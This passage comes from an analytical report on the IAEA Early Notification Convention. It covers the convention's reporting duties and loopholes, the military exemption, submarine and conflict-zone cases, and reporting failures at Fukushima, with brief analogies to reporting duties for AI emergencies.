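Under these conditions, a release must be likely, but its crossing a border and its significance abroad need only be possible. Berthold Moser, whose 1989 commentary the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reprinted, compared the English text with the equally authentic French one, which has the word "probablement". He concluded that a release that has not yet happened must be probable. A state whose damaged reactor might leak, but probably won't, therefore doesn't have to give notice. If a leak is probable, the state must give notice even when the wind will probably keep the material within its borders.

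The convention does not define "accident". Moser took the word to mean something that happens suddenly or within a very short time, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. On that reading, a waste store that seeped into a river for ten years might never create a duty to notify.

The duty to report falls on the state where the plant stands or the activity takes place, whoever owns the plant. For a ship or aircraft, Moser assigns it to the state that owns the craft or, if the owner is private, to the state of registration. For a space object, it falls on the launching state.

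### What the state must send

Article 2 requires a short message first and a fuller report afterwards. The state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, every country that the release physically affects or may affect. This first message has to give only the fact of the accident, its nature, the time and, "where appropriate", the exact location. The TASS statement of 28 April 1986 named the plant and mentioned a damaged reactor, so it would have met this standard if it had also given the time.

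The state must send the fuller report "promptly", and Article 5 lists its contents. The report must identify the facility, give the known or assumed cause, and explain how the state expects the accident to develop. It must give the release's quantity, composition, physical and chemical form, and effective height. It must also include the weather and water conditions, the state's radiation measurements, the protective measures taken or planned outside the plant, and a forecast of the release over time.

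Without this information, a government downwind would have to guess. The effective height is the level to which heat and momentum lift the plume, and it determines which winds carry the material away. The composition shows whether iodine tablets would help, since they don't protect against caesium. In the first hours, the protective measures may be the most revealing item, because a government that has begun to evacuate towns is taking the accident seriously, even if it has no figures to send yet.

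The duty to report covers only data "as then available to the notifying State Party", and the state has to describe the release only "as far as is practicable and appropriate". Some such limit is unavoidable, because after a bad accident nobody may know for days how much radioactive material has escaped. But no article obliges the state to measure anything, so a country with few instruments could comply with a nearly empty report. A neighbour that received one could not tell whether the sender lacked data or was withholding it.

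The state must add further information "at appropriate intervals", up to and including the end of the emergency. Recipients may use the information without restriction, unless the sender supplied it in confidence. A government that banned milk because of confidential figures could therefore be unable to show those figures to its farmers.

Under Article 6, a state that is already providing information about an accident must respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable", when an affected country asks for more information or for consultations. A government that only suspects an accident in a neighboring country has no right under the convention to an answer. Article 6 would not have helped the Swedish diplomats who made inquiries in Moscow on the afternoon of 28 April 1986.

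Article 7 is the most practical part of the treaty. Each state must tell the IAEA and the other parties which authority is responsible and which contact point sends and receives messages. The contact point must be available continuously. The IAEA keeps the list and must have its own contact point. These arrangements cost little and take effect before an accident happens.

Article 8 is the closest the convention comes to independent detection. A party that has no nuclear activities but borders a non-party with an active nuclear programme can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system. The article has little use now. North Korea is the clearest example of such a non-party, but all three of its neighbours have reactors, so none of them can make the request.

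### What the drafters left out

The convention sets no numerical threshold for "radiological safety significance", either as a quantity released or as a dose abroad. The IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987) reports figures from a speech to the special session by Hans Blix, the agency's director general, that show how much room this leaves. After Chernobyl, the authorities judged milk unfit to drink at 2,000 becquerels of iodine-131 in Britain and Sweden, 1,000 in Poland, 500 in Hungary, 370 in Austria and 20 in the West German state of Hesse. A release that brought a neighbour's milk to 400 becquerels would therefore have made it unfit to drink by Austria's standard but not by Sweden's.

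The phrase "for another State" suggests that the receiving country's standards should count, but the country with the accident has to apply them, probably without knowing what they are. The European Union later avoided this problem by basing its own reporting duty on the measures a government takes to protect its people.

The Early Notification Convention sets no deadline in hours. It requires notification "forthwith", meaning at once, but does not specify the moment from which to count. That could be when the accident happens, when the operator tells the government, or when the government concludes that the accident meets Article 1, and these moments can be far apart. At Chernobyl the Politburo was first told that the reactor was undamaged, and a government that believed such a report would conclude that it had nothing to notify.

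The convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site, demand records or declare that an accident has met the conditions for notification. It sets no penalty for late notification, false notification or silence. A party can withdraw on one year's notice.

### Disputes and reservations

If a state thinks another has broken the convention, Article 11 requires the two to consult first. If they have not settled the matter within a year, either may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. If they choose arbitration and cannot agree within six months on how to organise it, either may ask the court's president or the United Nations secretary-general to appoint the arbitrators. This process is too slow to help in an emergency, but a later ruling could establish what "likely" and "significance" mean.

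Article 11 also lets any state opt out of arbitration, the court or both when it signs or joins. According to the declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database, 37 of the 132 parties have rejected all or part of the procedure. They include the United States, Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel, Ukraine, Iran and Spain. Uzbekistan did so as recently as 2025. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only the United Kingdom has accepted the procedure in full. North Korea, which never ratified, opted out when it signed.

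The usual argument for opting out is that no state should have to appear before a court without agreeing to that particular case. The Soviet Union made this argument in 1986, and Hungary made a similar one. Hungary and Bulgaria opted out when they signed, but the database no longer lists a reservation for either.

The opt-out works in both directions. Norway has accepted the procedure and Russia has opted out, so neither can use it against the other. This removes the court from most of the disputes that would matter, because the states that opted out operate a large share of the world's reactors.

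### Three accidents put to the test

Suppose a reactor stands 20 kilometres from a border. Its cooling fails at midnight, and by four in the morning the fuel is melting. At ten the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, gives way while the wind is blowing towards the neighbouring country. At that point the state clearly must give notice at once, because a listed facility is releasing dangerous amounts of iodine.

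Whether the state had to report before ten depends on when a release became "likely". A cautious government would notify its neighbour at four, when the fuel began to melt, but a reluctant one could wait until the walls failed at ten and still maintain that it had notified "forthwith". Iodine tablets have to be taken early, so those six hours could determine whether they protect children in the neighbouring country.

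Suppose a filter fails at a factory that makes radioactive iodine for hospitals, and nobody notices for a month. Sensitive instruments in three other countries detect about 10 millionths of a becquerel of iodine-131 in each cubic metre of air. The factory is on the list, and its release has crossed several borders. But a person who breathed that air for the whole month would receive less than a ten-millionth of the dose people normally get from natural sources in a year. The release has no safety significance for anyone abroad, so the state has no duty to notify.

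That result is reasonable as radiation protection, but it creates a problem for the countries that detect the iodine. They don't know where it comes from, or whether a faint trace is part of a larger release. They may spend days looking for a leak at home, as the managers at Forsmark did for a morning in 1986. A cloud of ruthenium that spread over Europe in 2017 caused the same problem on a larger scale. One message from the source country would resolve the uncertainty, but the convention makes sending it optional.

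The hardest case is an accident that the containment has so far kept inside the plant. Suppose half the core melts, as it did at Three Mile Island, but the containment holds. Hydrogen is collecting under the roof, and the engineers put the chance of an explosion that would open the building at one in five. A neighbour 50 kilometres away would want to know, so that it could call in staff, check its stocks of iodine tablets and work out where the wind would carry a release. But a one-in-five chance is not "likely" in the ordinary sense of the word, so the state need not report the accident. Moser's reading leads to the same conclusion.

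Nobody outside the country can check that judgement either. Foreign laboratories could measure the factory's iodine, but a contained accident releases nothing for them to detect. The only evidence is the pressure and temperature readings in the plant's control room. A neighbouring state cannot demand these, because Article 6 applies only once the accident state has begun to provide information. If the containment holds, the accident state can then claim that its judgement was correct.

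A government that evacuated nearby villages would find it hard to maintain that no release was likely. The Dutch expert put a similar understanding on record in 1986. When Saudi Arabia joined in 1989 and Italy in 1990, both declared Article 1 unsatisfactory and said that states should report every accident, including those with effects only at home. Taken literally, that would produce so many trivial reports that the useful ones would be hard to find. A duty to report any serious damage to reactor fuel would have covered the hard case without that problem.

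The same difficulty would arise if an AI developer nearly lost control of a system. Only the developer would have evidence of how close the accident came, and a duty modelled on Article 1 would leave the judgement to the developer or its government.

### The military gap

Article 1 does not list nuclear weapons, so a state has no duty to report a warhead accident or a weapons test that sends fallout abroad, however serious. Moser attributed the omission to nuclear-armed states' refusal to accept international rules for their weapons.

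Article 3, the last-day compromise, instead provides that states "may notify" other accidents. They could already do so, since any government can send a message whenever it likes. The IAEA's duty to pass on notifications and the rules on what the fuller report must contain apply only to accidents that states must report under Article 2, so they don't cover voluntary notices. In practice the IAEA would be unlikely to withhold a voluntary notice, but the convention does not require it to pass one on.

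The exclusion covers more than weapons. Any accident that does not meet every condition in Article 1 falls under Article 3, including the contained meltdown and the iodine factory leak.

At the special session in September 1986, Belgium urged the nuclear-weapon states to announce that they would report such accidents voluntarily, according to the IAEA's record of a later meeting. Several had already promised this on the opening day. Boris Shcherbina, who had led the government commission at Chernobyl, made the promise for the Soviet Union. China (1986) repeated its promise in a note to the IAEA that November, and the United Kingdom restated its own when it ratified in 1990.

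| State | Promise | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1986 | To notify voluntarily of "any other nuclear accident" that had or might have radiological effects across a border | Any source, with no test of significance |
| Soviet Union, 1986 | Ready to notify "all nuclear accidents" that bring a danger of a release across a border | Apparently any source, with no test of significance |
| China, 1986 | To notify voluntarily of accidents outside Article 1 "which might produce transboundary radiological effects" | Any source, with no test of significance |
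| United Kingdom, 1986 | To inform the IAEA and countries at risk of an accident at its "military installations" | Military sites, but not clearly a warhead on a lorry or an aircraft |
| United Kingdom, 1990 | To notify "in practice" of accidents to "military facilities or equipment" | Weapons in transit as well, but only if the effects would meet the test in Article 1 |

France made a similar promise. When Egypt and Sri Lanka joined the treaty, they named France and the other four states in their declarations and said they read its scope in light of those promises.

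None of the promises in the table contains the word "weapon". On paper, the American, Soviet and Chinese promises are broader than the treaty, since they would cover a release that crossed a border without doing harm. The British one is narrower but easier to apply, because it identifies military accidents as its subject. All of them also promise less than Article 2 requires. For example, the American delegate promised notification and all available information for accidents under Article 1, but only notification for the rest.

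It is debatable whether these statements are binding. India complained of the treaty's "serious and inherent defects" but ratified it in 1988, saying it was relying on the "solemn assurances" of the five nuclear-weapon states. It said it considers public declarations of state policy as valid as other international commitments.

Some law supports India's position. *Nuclear Weapons and the Ecology* (Nanda and Lowe, 1990) recounts the lawsuits that Australia and New Zealand brought against France over nuclear tests in the South Pacific. In 1974, the International Court of Justice declined to rule on the merits because France was ending the tests, and reasoned that France had bound itself by announcing this publicly.

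But the court also required an intention to be bound, and the wording of the 1986 promises suggests that the states had none. The American and Chinese promises were expressly voluntary, the British government "intended" to inform others, and the Soviet Union was "prepared" to. These are better read as political promises. A state that broke one would lose face, but other states would probably have no legal claim against it.

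India and Pakistan have since become nuclear-armed states. In their declarations to the treaty, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea did not promise to report accidents with weapons. Saudi Arabia and Mauritius also protested against the military exemption, reasonably arguing that fallout from a military accident does the same harm as any other. Armed forces that use AI would presumably want a similar exemption from any treaty on AI emergencies.

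### Reactors at sea

The duty to report appears to cover a submarine's reactor, though not its warheads. Article 1 applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and the last two words would add little if the drafters had meant only power stations. Moser wrote that it makes no difference whether a reactor is stationary or mobile, or whether its use is civil or military. Blix told delegates at the special session that accidents in military nuclear installations "were also to be reported".

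India's declaration suggests otherwise. It complained that the convention should have covered accidents in any "vessel, aircraft, spacecraft" used for peaceful or military purposes, which implies that it did not. The wording of the list doesn't support that reading. The list distinguishes kinds of equipment, and only the entry on radioactive materials for farming, industry, medicine and research is limited by purpose. A state must therefore notify others if a fire melts a naval reactor close to a foreign coast, but not if a fire scatters plutonium from a torpedo on the same vessel.

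For a vessel on the high seas, the condition about effects abroad is the hardest to meet. Radioactive material that leaks into deep water hundreds of kilometres from land may never reach another country in a quantity that matters to health. Nearby countries may still care a great deal, because a rumour of contaminated fish could ruin a season's exports, but such commercial damage has no radiological significance.

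### Komsomolets, Tomsk-7 and the Kursk

The Soviet submarine Komsomolets caught fire in the Norwegian Sea on 7 April 1989 and sank some hours later. Forty-two of its 69 crew died. According to Norway's radiation authority, DSA (2024), the submarine had one reactor, which shut down early in the accident, and was reportedly carrying two nuclear torpedoes. Norway and the Soviet Union were already parties to the convention.

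Mikhail Gorbachev told the Norwegian prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, about the submarine accident in a message that arrived at about five on Saturday morning. Randal (1989), in *Soviets Say 42 Killed Aboard Sub*, reported that the fire had started some 18 hours earlier and that Moscow had told London over an hour before it told Oslo. A Norwegian spokesman made clear that officials resented the delay, and called the Soviet information "accurate but scant". He described the sinking as an accident at sea and not a diplomatic incident. None of the officials Randal quoted accused Moscow of breaking the convention.

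They would have had a weak case. The reactor was on the list, but Moscow said the crew had made it safe, and the first Norwegian samples contained less than 0.1 becquerels per kilogram of water, a level officials called insignificant. If no release was likely, Gorbachev had no duty to send his message.

The treaty did not cover the torpedoes, and the Soviet government was slower to disclose them. TASS confirmed on Sunday that there were two warheads on board. At a press conference before then, the head of Norway's nuclear accident committee could only discuss what would happen "if" the submarine carried any. The Soviet promise of 1986 made no difference, because it too applied only if there was a danger of a release across a border.

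The delay probably did not harm any Norwegians, but Soviet sailors may have died because of it. Bellona (1999), a Norwegian environmental group, points out that the Northern Fleet never asked Norway for help, although Norwegian helicopters would have had six hours to respond between the fire and the sinking. The two countries had no agreement on sea rescue in northern waters. Norway has continued to monitor the wreck, whose reactor still holds about 3 petabecquerels, mainly caesium-137 and strontium-90.

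On 6 April 1993 a tank of uranium and plutonium solution exploded at a reprocessing plant in Tomsk-7, a closed city in Siberia. The plant had made plutonium for Soviet weapons. The explosion damaged the building and contaminated more than 100 square kilometres to the north-east, so there was no doubt that a release had occurred. There was also little doubt that the plant was on the convention's list of covered facilities, since a reprocessing plant is a fuel cycle facility and, on Moser's reading, the military use of its product is irrelevant.

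The accident did not meet the remaining condition. The nearest foreign country, Kazakhstan, is more than 500 kilometres away in roughly the opposite direction, and the material that fell near the plant posed no serious risk to anyone abroad. News of the explosion was public within a day, but the convention probably did not require Russia to tell any other government. The same explosion 20 kilometres from a border would have required immediate notice. It is harder to judge whether the convention allowed Russia's later silence about the 2019 explosion at the Nyonoksa weapons test site, because outsiders could only infer what kind of nuclear device was involved.

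The Kursk, a Russian submarine with two reactors, sank in the Barents Sea on 12 August 2000 after explosions in its torpedo compartment. All 118 people on board died. The Russian navy announced the accident on Monday, about two days later, and at first described it as a technical fault that had left the submarine on the sea bed. MarineLink's *Norway Holds Emergency Meeting Regarding Sub* (2000) repeats that version and reports that Norway called a meeting of its crisis committee for nuclear accidents that afternoon. The radiation authority was still seeking information from Russia, the other Nordic countries and Norway's armed forces.

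Both reactors had shut down, and later measurements found no significant leak. Under the convention, Russia could argue that a release had never been likely, so its two days of silence broke no duty to notify.

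## What does the IAEA do when a report arrives?

A report to the IAEA starts with plant staff reading their instruments. Every nuclear power plant keeps a list of alarming conditions, such as the loss of all power to the cooling pumps, and each condition corresponds to one of the five emergency classes defined in the IAEA's safety standards.

| Class | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| General emergency | Protective measures on the site and outside it |
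| Site area emergency | Protective measures on the site and close to it |
| Facility emergency | Protective measures on the site only |
| Alert | Staff assess the event and try to stop it getting worse |
| Other nuclear or radiological emergency | Protective measures anywhere else, for example where somebody finds a lost radiation source |

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre (IEC) goes into full operation when a report meets set criteria, such as a declared emergency at a nuclear power plant, according to Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, which reprints an IAEA text. The centre's staff do not first have to decide whether a release is "likely". The drafters of the 1986 conventions removed the link between the duty to notify and a domestic alert, and emergency classes have partly restored it.

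This helps when half of a reactor's core has melted but the containment is intact, as at Three Mile Island, where the operators declared a general emergency about three and a half hours after the accident began. A neighbouring government that heard of such a declaration today would know enough to call in its staff. But the convention still does not oblige a state to pass the declaration on if it thinks a release is unlikely.

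### From the plant to Vienna

National rules set the deadlines for reporting within a country. In the United States, a plant's operators have long had fifteen minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show the condition, and another fifteen to notify state and local authorities. They must notify the federal regulator within an hour of the declaration. The convention requires governments to notify each other "forthwith", without setting a specific time limit.

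The competent authority, which each party names under Article 7, decides whether the accident calls for a notification, a voluntary report or nothing. The contact point then sends any message. In some countries one office does both jobs, while in others the contact point is a police or civil defence desk staffed around the clock, whose duty officer may know little about reactors.

The IAEA's *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* sets out what these offices should send and how. It separates obligatory notifications from voluntary reports and provides standard forms for both. The IAEA revised the 2012 edition to include lessons from real events and exercises and to reflect changes to USIE, the secure website where states post and read accident messages. The manual is guidance, so a state that ignores it does not break a treaty unless it also violates the convention.

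An official with a USIE account fills in the form online. The form always puts the facility, the time, the emergency class and the release in the same places, which helps a duty officer in another country who has to read it at night in a second language. The IAEA says that governments in an emergency need quick, authoritative and verified information. The IEC has to manage the conflict between speed and the other two needs.

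### What the Centre does with the message

The IEC has 29 permanent experts and can call on more than 200 other staff in a major emergency. When a report comes in, staff first check it with the sender, using the contact details the state registered in advance. A forged report of a meltdown, or a genuine report with a misplaced decimal point, could start a needless evacuation.

Under Article 4 of the Early Notification Convention, the agency must "forthwith" inform the parties, its member states, any other state that the release may affect and the relevant international organisations. It must also send more detailed follow-up data, but only to those who request them. This distinction matters much less now that contact points can read the follow-up forms on the USIE website without asking the agency.

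The other organisations work from a joint emergency plan that divides up the tasks. Weather centres belonging to the World Meteorological Organization calculate where the plume will go, and the World Health Organization advises on health. The Nuclear Energy Agency, or NEA, surveys the decisions that governments outside the accident country take to protect their people. A health minister who is about to ban milk can use the survey to check whether a neighbouring country has done so.

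Besides relaying messages, the IEC offers help to the state where the accident happened and issues public statements. Since Fukushima, it has also been responsible for assessing how an accident may develop. It runs a database of radiation readings, the International Radiation Monitoring Information System, through which 51 member states regularly shared data in 2024, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). Georgia and Morocco also sent readings routinely. The database partly fills the role of the article on shared measurements that the drafters dropped in 1986, but states join voluntarily, and most parties to the convention do not contribute regularly.

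When the competent authorities met in Vienna in June 2024, participants suggested improving the quality of these data and having countries send them more often. Infrequent readings are of little use for tracking a plume that can cross a small country in an afternoon.

The Centre depends on the sender's cooperation. If a government does not answer, the most the Centre can do is tell the other member states so, as it did in March 2026.

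### The ordinary traffic

Most of what reaches the IEC is unrelated to reactor accidents. In 2024 the agency learned of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities, about as many as in other recent years. The total includes events reported by competent authorities and those the agency noticed through earthquake alerts and news reports, so an earthquake near a reactor can be counted even if the plant is undamaged.

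Very few of these events could have met the test in Article 1. No accident in 2024 is known to have met it, and the number of compulsory notifications that year was probably zero.

The agency's public list of events rated on the INES scale gives a better idea of the daily work. It had 24 entries in November 2026. The newest came from Mexico, where thieves took medical radioisotopes during transport early on 7 November. A research institute reported the theft to the national regulator at 00:46, and the regulator's entry appeared on the list three days later with a rating of 1. An American entry from July is rated 2. A trainee using a radiation source for industrial imaging received more than the annual dose limit after failing to check with a meter that the source had gone back into its shielding.

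Neither event had effects abroad that would trigger the convention. Reports like these keep the channel in use between large accidents, so regulators already know the website and the people in Vienna when something worse happens.

### Do the contact points answer?

The IAEA sends test messages to the emergency contact points and asks them to confirm receipt through USIE and other channels such as email and fax. 51% of them did so in 2023 and 42% in 2024.

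More than half appear to have failed the simplest test of their duty to be available continuously. The result may look worse than it is, because a duty officer can read a test message without confirming it. The agency's review also describes participation in most of its smaller exercises as high. But someone sending a real warning would not know whether an unconfirmed message had been read either.

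Staff shortages probably explain some of the silence. When member states assessed their own emergency arrangements in 2024, staffing for response organisations was one of the two areas where they reported the least progress. A country with no reactors may have only a few radiation specialists and no money for a night shift.

The figure is relevant to anyone who wants a similar network for AI emergencies. States have named many contact points, but only regular testing showed how many respond. Responses have kept declining even though the results are published every year.

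### The exercises

The agency tests the two conventions through exercises called ConvEx, at three levels. ConvEx-1 checks whether messages get through and contact points respond. ConvEx-2 rehearses one part of the system at a time, such as filling in the reporting forms, requesting help or dealing with the press. ConvEx-3 simulates a whole accident, with governments making decisions in real time, and takes place every three to five years.

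The seventh ConvEx-3 ran for 36 hours on 24 and 25 June 2025. It simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant, also the subject of an exercise in 2005. World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA and Romania hosting nuclear emergency exercise* (2025) that more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part. Bulgaria and Moldova worked with Romania on a regional response, and helicopter crews practised measuring radiation from the air.

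Most participants in the exercise practised interpreting information and making decisions. In Lithuania, more than 1,000 kilometres from Cernavodă, staff at the regulator, VATESI, followed and analysed the simulated accident and prepared information for others. According to the IAEA, an expanded social media simulator also tested how well officials could communicate with the public while rumours spread.

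The agency planned to collect lessons from participants at a technical meeting after the exercise. JOIFF's *International Nuclear Emergency Drill Evaluates Global Response to Simulated Reactor Crisis* (2025), from an organisation for industrial fire and emergency crews, reported that the findings would also feed into a conference in Riyadh that December. The failure rate in the message tests shows weaknesses more clearly than anything the agency announced about the large exercise at the time.

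The IAEA shares its exercise schedules in advance so that more countries can join. This produces good attendance, but it also lets ministries put their best people on duty for the day. The exercises may therefore not test how ministries would respond when those people are off duty, as they might be on a Sunday, the day the Chernobyl cloud reached Scandinavia.

The previous full exercise, in October 2021, simulated an accident at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates. On 17 May 2026, a drone carrying a large explosive charge struck the plant. The IAEA (2026) told its Board that the strike damaged an electrical installation and that Barakah needed diesel generators for backup power. By then, the planners of the Romanian exercise had begun to include cyberattacks and physical security after seeing what was happening in Ukraine.

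### Zaporizhzhya

The 1986 system assumes that the government with the duty to report also controls the plant. That was no longer true at the Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, after Russian forces seized it on 4 March 2022. Ukraine's regulator was still the IAEA's official source, but the control room staff now answered to a Russian commander. Within days Ukraine told the agency that the occupiers had switched off some mobile networks and the internet at the site, so the regulator could no longer get reliable information in the normal way.

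It is not obvious which state would have to report a leak at the plant. Article 1 covers facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control". Nearly all governments consider the plant to be under Ukraine's jurisdiction, but Russia controls it. Both are parties, so the sensible reading is that neither could use the other's position as an excuse for not reporting.

The convention also uses the word "accident", which does not ordinarily cover shelling. The IEC avoids this problem by responding to any nuclear or radiological emergency, whatever the cause.

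The agency dealt with the problem of sources by sending its own staff to Ukraine. They have been at Zaporizhzhya since September 2022, and the agency kept people at all five nuclear sites in the country throughout 2024. The staff assess conditions against seven requirements that the agency set out in the first week of the invasion, including reliable outside power and reliable communication with the regulator. In 2024 the agency judged that all seven were fully or partly compromised at Zaporizhzhya.

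The staff can confirm mostly what they see, hear and measure. In September 2025 they heard shelling near the plant and saw black smoke from three places, according to an update that Counter-IED Report republished. By early October the plant had run on emergency generators for ten days. Its six reactors were shut down, but their fuel still gives off heat, and pumps have to keep water moving over it. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, was negotiating with both governments over how to restore the power line.

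The staff usually cannot establish who fired. The agency said that direct attacks on the plant on 7 April 2024 breached its principles for protecting the site, but it did not name an attacker. The plant's Russian managers have also kept inspectors out of some areas at times, including turbine halls. Still, governments across Europe have had regular first-hand reports from a front line, far more than the Soviet Union gave them in 1986. These reports are possible because Ukraine invited the inspectors and Russia accepted their presence.

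### Strikes on Iranian sites

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Grossi warned the Board on 16 June that the fighting increased the chance of a radiological release with serious consequences, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on safety status of Iran's nuclear facilities* (2025). Iran is a party to the Early Notification Convention, and at that stage its authorities were answering the agency. They told it that radiation levels outside the sites had not risen, and the agency passed this on.

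The IAEA had inspectors in Iran but could not send them to the bombed buildings. Its own evidence came mainly from satellite images, which showed damage to the enrichment plant at Natanz but not radiation levels. After the American strikes, the IAEA confirmed only that nobody had reported an increase in radiation outside the sites.

The Iranian figures were believable because enrichment plants hold uranium, mostly as a gas that reacts with moisture in the air and settles close by. It is dangerous to people at the site but poses little danger to people across a border, so Iran may never have owed anyone a notification. A hit on the working reactor at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, could have endangered people in other countries.

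The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by that November, but that full inspections had not resumed. Although these are weapons inspections under a separate agreement, they still matter in an emergency, because the agency knows less about what a bomb might release from a building it has not seen for months.

Fighting resumed in 2026, and this time the channel failed. On 2 March the IEC was trying to reach Iran's nuclear regulator but had received "no response so far" (IAEA, 2026). Iran may have been unable to reply rather than unwilling. The IAEA (2026) told a special session of the Board that day that the conflict was limiting communications.

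The agency put a regional network of safety monitors on alert, and by 2 March it could report that radiation in the countries bordering Iran was at its usual background level. It also had no indication that the attacks had hit nuclear facilities, but this was a weaker statement because Iran, the country best placed to know, was not answering.

Radiation readings outside Iran could show that no plume had arrived, but neighbouring countries still needed Iran to warn them of an imminent release. In June 2026 the Board again demanded that Iran cooperate and open its nuclear sites to inspectors, according to an Associated Press report in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026).

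## How well did reporting work at Fukushima?

Japan, unlike Iran in 2026, responded when the IAEA contacted it. Its regulator was in contact with the agency 95 minutes after the earthquake of 11 March 2011, and the government sent more than 950 messages in the next twelve weeks. But Japan could not give other governments a rough estimate of how much radioactivity had escaped until a month had passed. The plant's owner took two months to confirm that the fuel in one reactor had melted and fallen to the bottom of its vessel.

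### The first evening

The earthquake struck at 14:46 Japanese time on a Friday. The three working reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. At 15:36 a tsunami flooded the site and disabled the diesel generators that powered the cooling pumps. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), told officials at 15:42 that it had lost power. In the same minute, by coincidence, the IAEA's earthquake specialists alerted the agency's duty officer in Vienna.

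The IAEA made first contact, according to its 2015 study *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. Its staff reached Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, at 16:21 and posted a notice for other governments at 17:06. Many contact points did not confirm that they had read it, so staff in Vienna had to follow up by telephone. At about 17:00, Prime Minister Naoto Kan, who wanted much the same information as the IAEA, called in the head of the regulator to explain the state of the plant, according to *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, part of the Japanese government's own inquiry.

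In its first standard message, at 17:45, the regulator mentioned only Onagawa, a plant further up the coast that had reported a fire. It added Fukushima Daiichi an hour later. By then TEPCO had told officials that it could not get water into the reactors with the emergency pumps.

Information reached the public even more slowly. The government declared a nuclear emergency at 19:03, according to *The Communication of Information Such as Evacuation Orders* (Hatanaka, Yoshida and colleagues, 2014). The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) mentions only a "heightened state of alert" at 20:45 and does not use the word "emergency" to describe the plant until 04:30 the next morning. Language was one cause of delay, because at first the agency received mostly Japanese press releases, which its staff translated themselves.

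Reporting also suffered because Japan had not registered the emergency headquarters in the prime minister's office as a contact point. The headquarters was directing the response and publishing information that other countries could have used, but at first none of it went to the IAEA.

### What other governments learned, and when

| Event | Time in Japan | When word went abroad | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
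| Tsunami floods the plant | 11 March, 15:36 | 11 March, 18:45, when the regulator first mentioned the plant to the IAEA | 3 hours |
| Fuel in Unit 1 melts | Night of 11 March | 12 May, when TEPCO announced it | 2 months |
| Explosion at Unit 1 | 12 March, 15:36 | 12 March, 18:43, from the IAEA | 3 hours |
| Explosion at Unit 3 | 14 March, about 11:00 | 14 March, 11:45, from the IAEA | 45 minutes |
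| Radiation at the plant rises sharply | 15 March, morning | 15 March, 14:10, from the IAEA | Several hours |
| Most of the radioactivity escapes | From 15 March | 12 April, when Japan published its first estimates | 4 weeks |

Other governments learned within hours what people could see or measure at the plant gate. They did not learn what had happened inside the reactors for weeks or months, even though that determined how much radioactivity would escape.

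Some of this delay was unavoidable, because the people at the plant did not know the condition of the reactors either. The tsunami had cut the power to their instruments, and the Unit 1 water-level gauge gave false readings. At 06:10 on 12 March the IAEA passed on an assurance from Japan that water still covered the fuel in all three reactors, but much of the fuel in Unit 1 had already melted.

The plant's staff also did not share everything they suspected. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which can cool a reactor for some hours without pumps. Operators in the control room came to think that it was not working, but this never reached the plant's emergency headquarters as the control room's agreed view, according to the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026). The commission found that information did not flow well even among the 27 people around the headquarters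 table. Under any treaty, Japan could not have told Sweden or South Korea that Unit 1 had lost its cooling if the plant's director did not know it.

Officials in Tokyo had other information that they held back or overlooked. On the afternoon of 12 March, the regulator's spokesman told reporters that a core meltdown seemed to be under way. He was right, but the prime minister's office was unhappy about the announcement. The spokesman soon asked to be replaced, and his successors stopped using the word "meltdown". From then on, the regulator and TEPCO cleared their announcements with the prime minister's office. On 14 March, TEPCO held back news of dangerous pressure in Unit 3 while it waited for approval. The regulator announced the pressure at 09:15, less than two hours before the building exploded.

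The reporting of radiation measurements was a worse failure. Air samples taken in the town of Namie seven hours before the first explosion contained tellurium-132, a sign of badly overheated fuel. The local response centre sent its results to Tokyo, where staff published only those that had arrived as finished tables. Most of the readings from the first five days were not published until 3 June. Article 5 of the Early Notification Convention calls for exactly this kind of data.

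Japan cooperated by any ordinary measure. It notified the IAEA on the first evening, answered questions and let foreign experts in, but it could not say what was happening inside its reactors. The prompt notification gave other governments time to call in their staff, but they still lacked a diagnosis because nobody had made one. If a company could not tell what its failing AI system had done, its government would be in the same position.

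### Why the rating went from 3 to 7

The regulator rated the accident four times on the INES scale, and always provisionally:

- Level 3 on the morning of 12 March, because the plant had lost its safety systems
- Level 4 for Unit 1 shortly after midnight the same night
- Level 5 for Units 1, 2 and 3 on 18 March
- Level 7 on 12 April

The World Nuclear Association's *Fukushima* reports an estimate by Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission that most of the radioactive release occurred in the two days after Unit 2's containment apparently ruptured on 15 March. The accident's severity rating did not reflect this until four weeks later, and to anyone following the news, the accident seemed to be getting steadily worse for a month.

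The official responsible for the rating wanted firm evidence before each increase. Level 5 requires signs that the fuel has released more than a few percent of the core's radioactive material. TEPCO had reported by 15 March that tens of percent of the fuel was damaged, but he did not count this as evidence of a release, because a cracked fuel rod does not necessarily release its contents. Levels 6 and 7 depend only on how much radioactive material has reached the environment, and nobody could measure that at the source.

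The Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, got round this by estimating the release from radiation readings outside the plant, and arrived at 630 petabecquerels. The regulator had a computer estimate, but its technical advisers considered it too rough to use for a rating. Once the two figures proved to be of the same order of magnitude, the regulator published its estimate too, at 370 petabecquerels. Both figures were far above the threshold for level 7. The regulator doubled its estimate to 770 in June, and the commission cut its own to 570 in August.

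His caution about each figure was defensible, but the result was misleading. The separate ratings for each reactor confused the public, foreign authorities disputed them, and every upgrade caused new alarm. It would have been more honest for officials to say in March that the accident was at least level 5 and possibly level 7, but INES has no way to express a range.

### The IAEA as messenger

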